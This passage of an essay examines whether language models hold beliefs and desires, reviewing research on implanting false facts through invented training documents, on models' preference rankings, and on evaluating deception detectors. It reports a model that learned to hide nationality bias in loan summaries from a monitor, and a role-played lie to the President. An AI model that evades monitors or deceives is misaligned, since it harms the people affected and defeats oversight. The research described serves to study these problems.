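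All four standards come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that the better a representation meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as like a belief. This resembles the argument for degrees, applied to inner states instead of behaviour. But the uniformity standard is there partly to help investigators. With better tools, they might find one method that reads beliefs about cities and numbers equally well, and the model would then score higher without having changed. Low uniformity is therefore weak evidence about how far a model is a believer. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model with many piecemeal ways of tracking truth would have beliefs in some sense, though no single representation of them.

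### How deeply models hold implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to ordinary belief by trying to make models believe 24 false claims. These ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They implanted most of the claims one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B by writing a persuasive prompt, editing the parts of the model linked to the claim, or training the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

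They then asked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally the way it represents known truths. For the claim about cakes, a related task might be writing software for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance.

| Method | Uses the claim in related tasks | Keeps to it when challenged | Ordinary truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
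| Prompt | Usually | Often gives it up | Usually reads it as true |
| Direct editing | Poorly | Poorly | Poor results |
| Training on documents | Usually | Usually | Usually reads it as true |

All three methods did worst with the most absurd claims. The row for prompts supports the idea that a model can meet some conditions for belief without meeting others. A prompted model acted on the claim and seemed to represent it as true, but gave it up under pressure. A model trained on the claim about gravity was also inconsistent. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel could describe this as an in-between belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that the model stores both laws and that different tasks retrieve different ones.

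In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that catching a falsehood this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected that difference.

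Sticking to a claim under challenge is also ambiguous evidence. For four turns, a second model pointed out contradictions that followed from the false claim, and the trained models often defended it with details from their invented documents. This makes the claim look like a firmly held belief, but a system that ignores good arguments does badly on another condition for intentionality, sensitivity to evidence. Stubbornness doesn't rule out belief, since people can be stubborn about their beliefs too. But under a score based only on resistance, a dogmatic system would count as more of a believer than an open-minded one.

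Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to instil beliefs as easily as prompting does and as deeply as training does. They trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag containing the fact, hoping it would come to believe whatever the tag contained. They counted a response as showing belief only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts not seen in training, the share of responses showing belief rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The trained model was still easier to talk out of a claim than models trained on that claim alone.

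On the more demanding tests, when the original model went along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from, so its score of 0.09 does not mean that it usually rejected the facts. The measure may be too strict, since a person can cite the newspaper where she read something and still believe it completely. It can also be too easy to satisfy. Sutradhar and Roger raised the model's scores further on several tests by rewarding it for acting on facts without naming the source, but they recognise that training a model to pass a test makes the result harder to trust.

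Sutradhar and Roger therefore also looked for signs of words such as "false" or "wrong" in the model's internal states. These signs were common when the original model processed a false fact and rare when the trained model did. This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't merely hiding its disbelief, though a novelist absorbed in a story about dragons may not be thinking "false" either, despite not believing the story. Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean only that the model behaves as if it believes, which is close to Chalmers's notion of a quasi-belief.

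### Whether preferences affect what models do

Desires have had similar tests. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They swapped the order of the options to reduce its influence, then looked for a set of numbers that would predict the choices. In their formula, the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

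*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average value to the model, σ² measures how much that value varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The largest models were very consistent. They preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples, whereas random choices would produce such a cycle 25% of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the outcome they valued most in more than 60% of cases. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's fitted values implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful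 sense.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gives a reason for caution, since it found models' cultural preferences to be erratic and highly dependent on context. Preferences may be orderly when the questions all have the same form and change when the form does. A forced choice also produces an answer even if the model has no preference, although pure indifference would not explain why the answers form such a stable ranking.

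Even a stable ranking need not be a set of desires. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed a lever less for food they had come to dislike, so the value of the food affected their work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for something similar in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2:

1. They worked out each model's ranking of outcomes. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of choices that had not been used to construct them.
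2. They asked the model to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation, as part of a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome.
3. They gave the model the same task twice, once with an outcome it ranked high and once with one it ranked low.
4. Other models judged which piece was better, without knowing which outcome went with it.

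| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

On the face of it, the models fail the desire test, because they worked no better for what they said they preferred in any combination of model and task. They could have done better, since the appeal to do well improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations.

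Other explanations are possible. Many of the outcomes were lives saved in one country or another, and a doctor who would save one patient before another if forced to choose may still work equally hard for both. The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed. The results for harmful outcomes show that a stated outcome can make some difference, but perhaps only because developers train models to resist harmful requests. Zhou and Ackerman therefore have good evidence that a consistent ranking doesn't show that a model will work for what it ranks highly, but not that models have no desires.

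A test based on choices alone also faces Bennett's problem of trade-offs between beliefs and desires. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) tries to separate the two by asking a model how likely it thinks various things are, then estimating from its decisions how much it values the outcomes. A bad decision can then count as a factual mistake or as a sign of bad preferences. Models did not maximise expected utility on this test, so they are not perfectly rational, though people aren't either. The method describes only behaviour, so it cannot show what produces the choices.

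### Role-play and changes of context

People who work with language models routinely explain the models' behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a programmer who realises that a model "thinks" she is using different software from what she is actually using, and corrects the prompt. They point out that explaining a model this way takes no effort and often helps people get it to do what they want.

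Smith and colleagues share Dennett's view of belief but think that some ascriptions are much harder to get right with models than with people or animals, partly because models readily play roles. In one test, the prompt describes the model as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been a security breach, and the President is asking about it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure and also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as in a novel. The test would count this answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in that situation. It may have been writing a character who lies, as an author does, without lying itself.

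Other prompts seem to change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. After the fictional scenarios, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly once it was told it could stop role-playing. So when Gemini writes "I am Qwen", it may be stating a quasi-belief, telling a story or following an instruction. An observer has to try other prompts to find out which, but each new prompt may also change the belief being measured.

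Bennett's two remedies for trade-offs, tying beliefs to the surroundings and assuming steady desires, don't help much with chatbots. A chatbot's surroundings are mostly the prompt, which it may take as fact or fiction. Smith and colleagues note that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are good guesses about what an animal wants, but nobody knows which drives, if any, to ascribe to a model. A chatbot also offers few actions to compare with its words. Juliet's grading casts doubt on what she says about racial equality, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, observers can only compare one piece of text with another. Agents that edit files or send messages give observers more evidence.

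Treating each thread as a separate subject explains why a model can be Qwen in one conversation and Gemini in another, but not what a thread believes while it plays the secret agent. One could say that the character believes he is in the White House and the thread doesn't. But this adds another candidate to Chalmers's list, and an observer would need to know whether the character or the thread was answering.

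Role-play also makes it hard to test for beliefs about beliefs. Smith and colleagues distinguish deception that is a conditioned response from deception that aims to change what someone believes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without thinking about what its owner believes. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not detect.

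As with the vervets' alarm calls, this behaviour has a low reading, that the model may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about certain applicants, and a high reading, that it may have been trying to keep the monitor from noticing the bias. Because the training was so narrow, Smith and colleagues expect the low reading to be correct, but they say the question needs investigation. An experimenter could tell the model that the monitor had been switched off, or that it now penalised harsh language instead. If the high reading is correct, the model should change how it writes, as long as it believes the experimenter.
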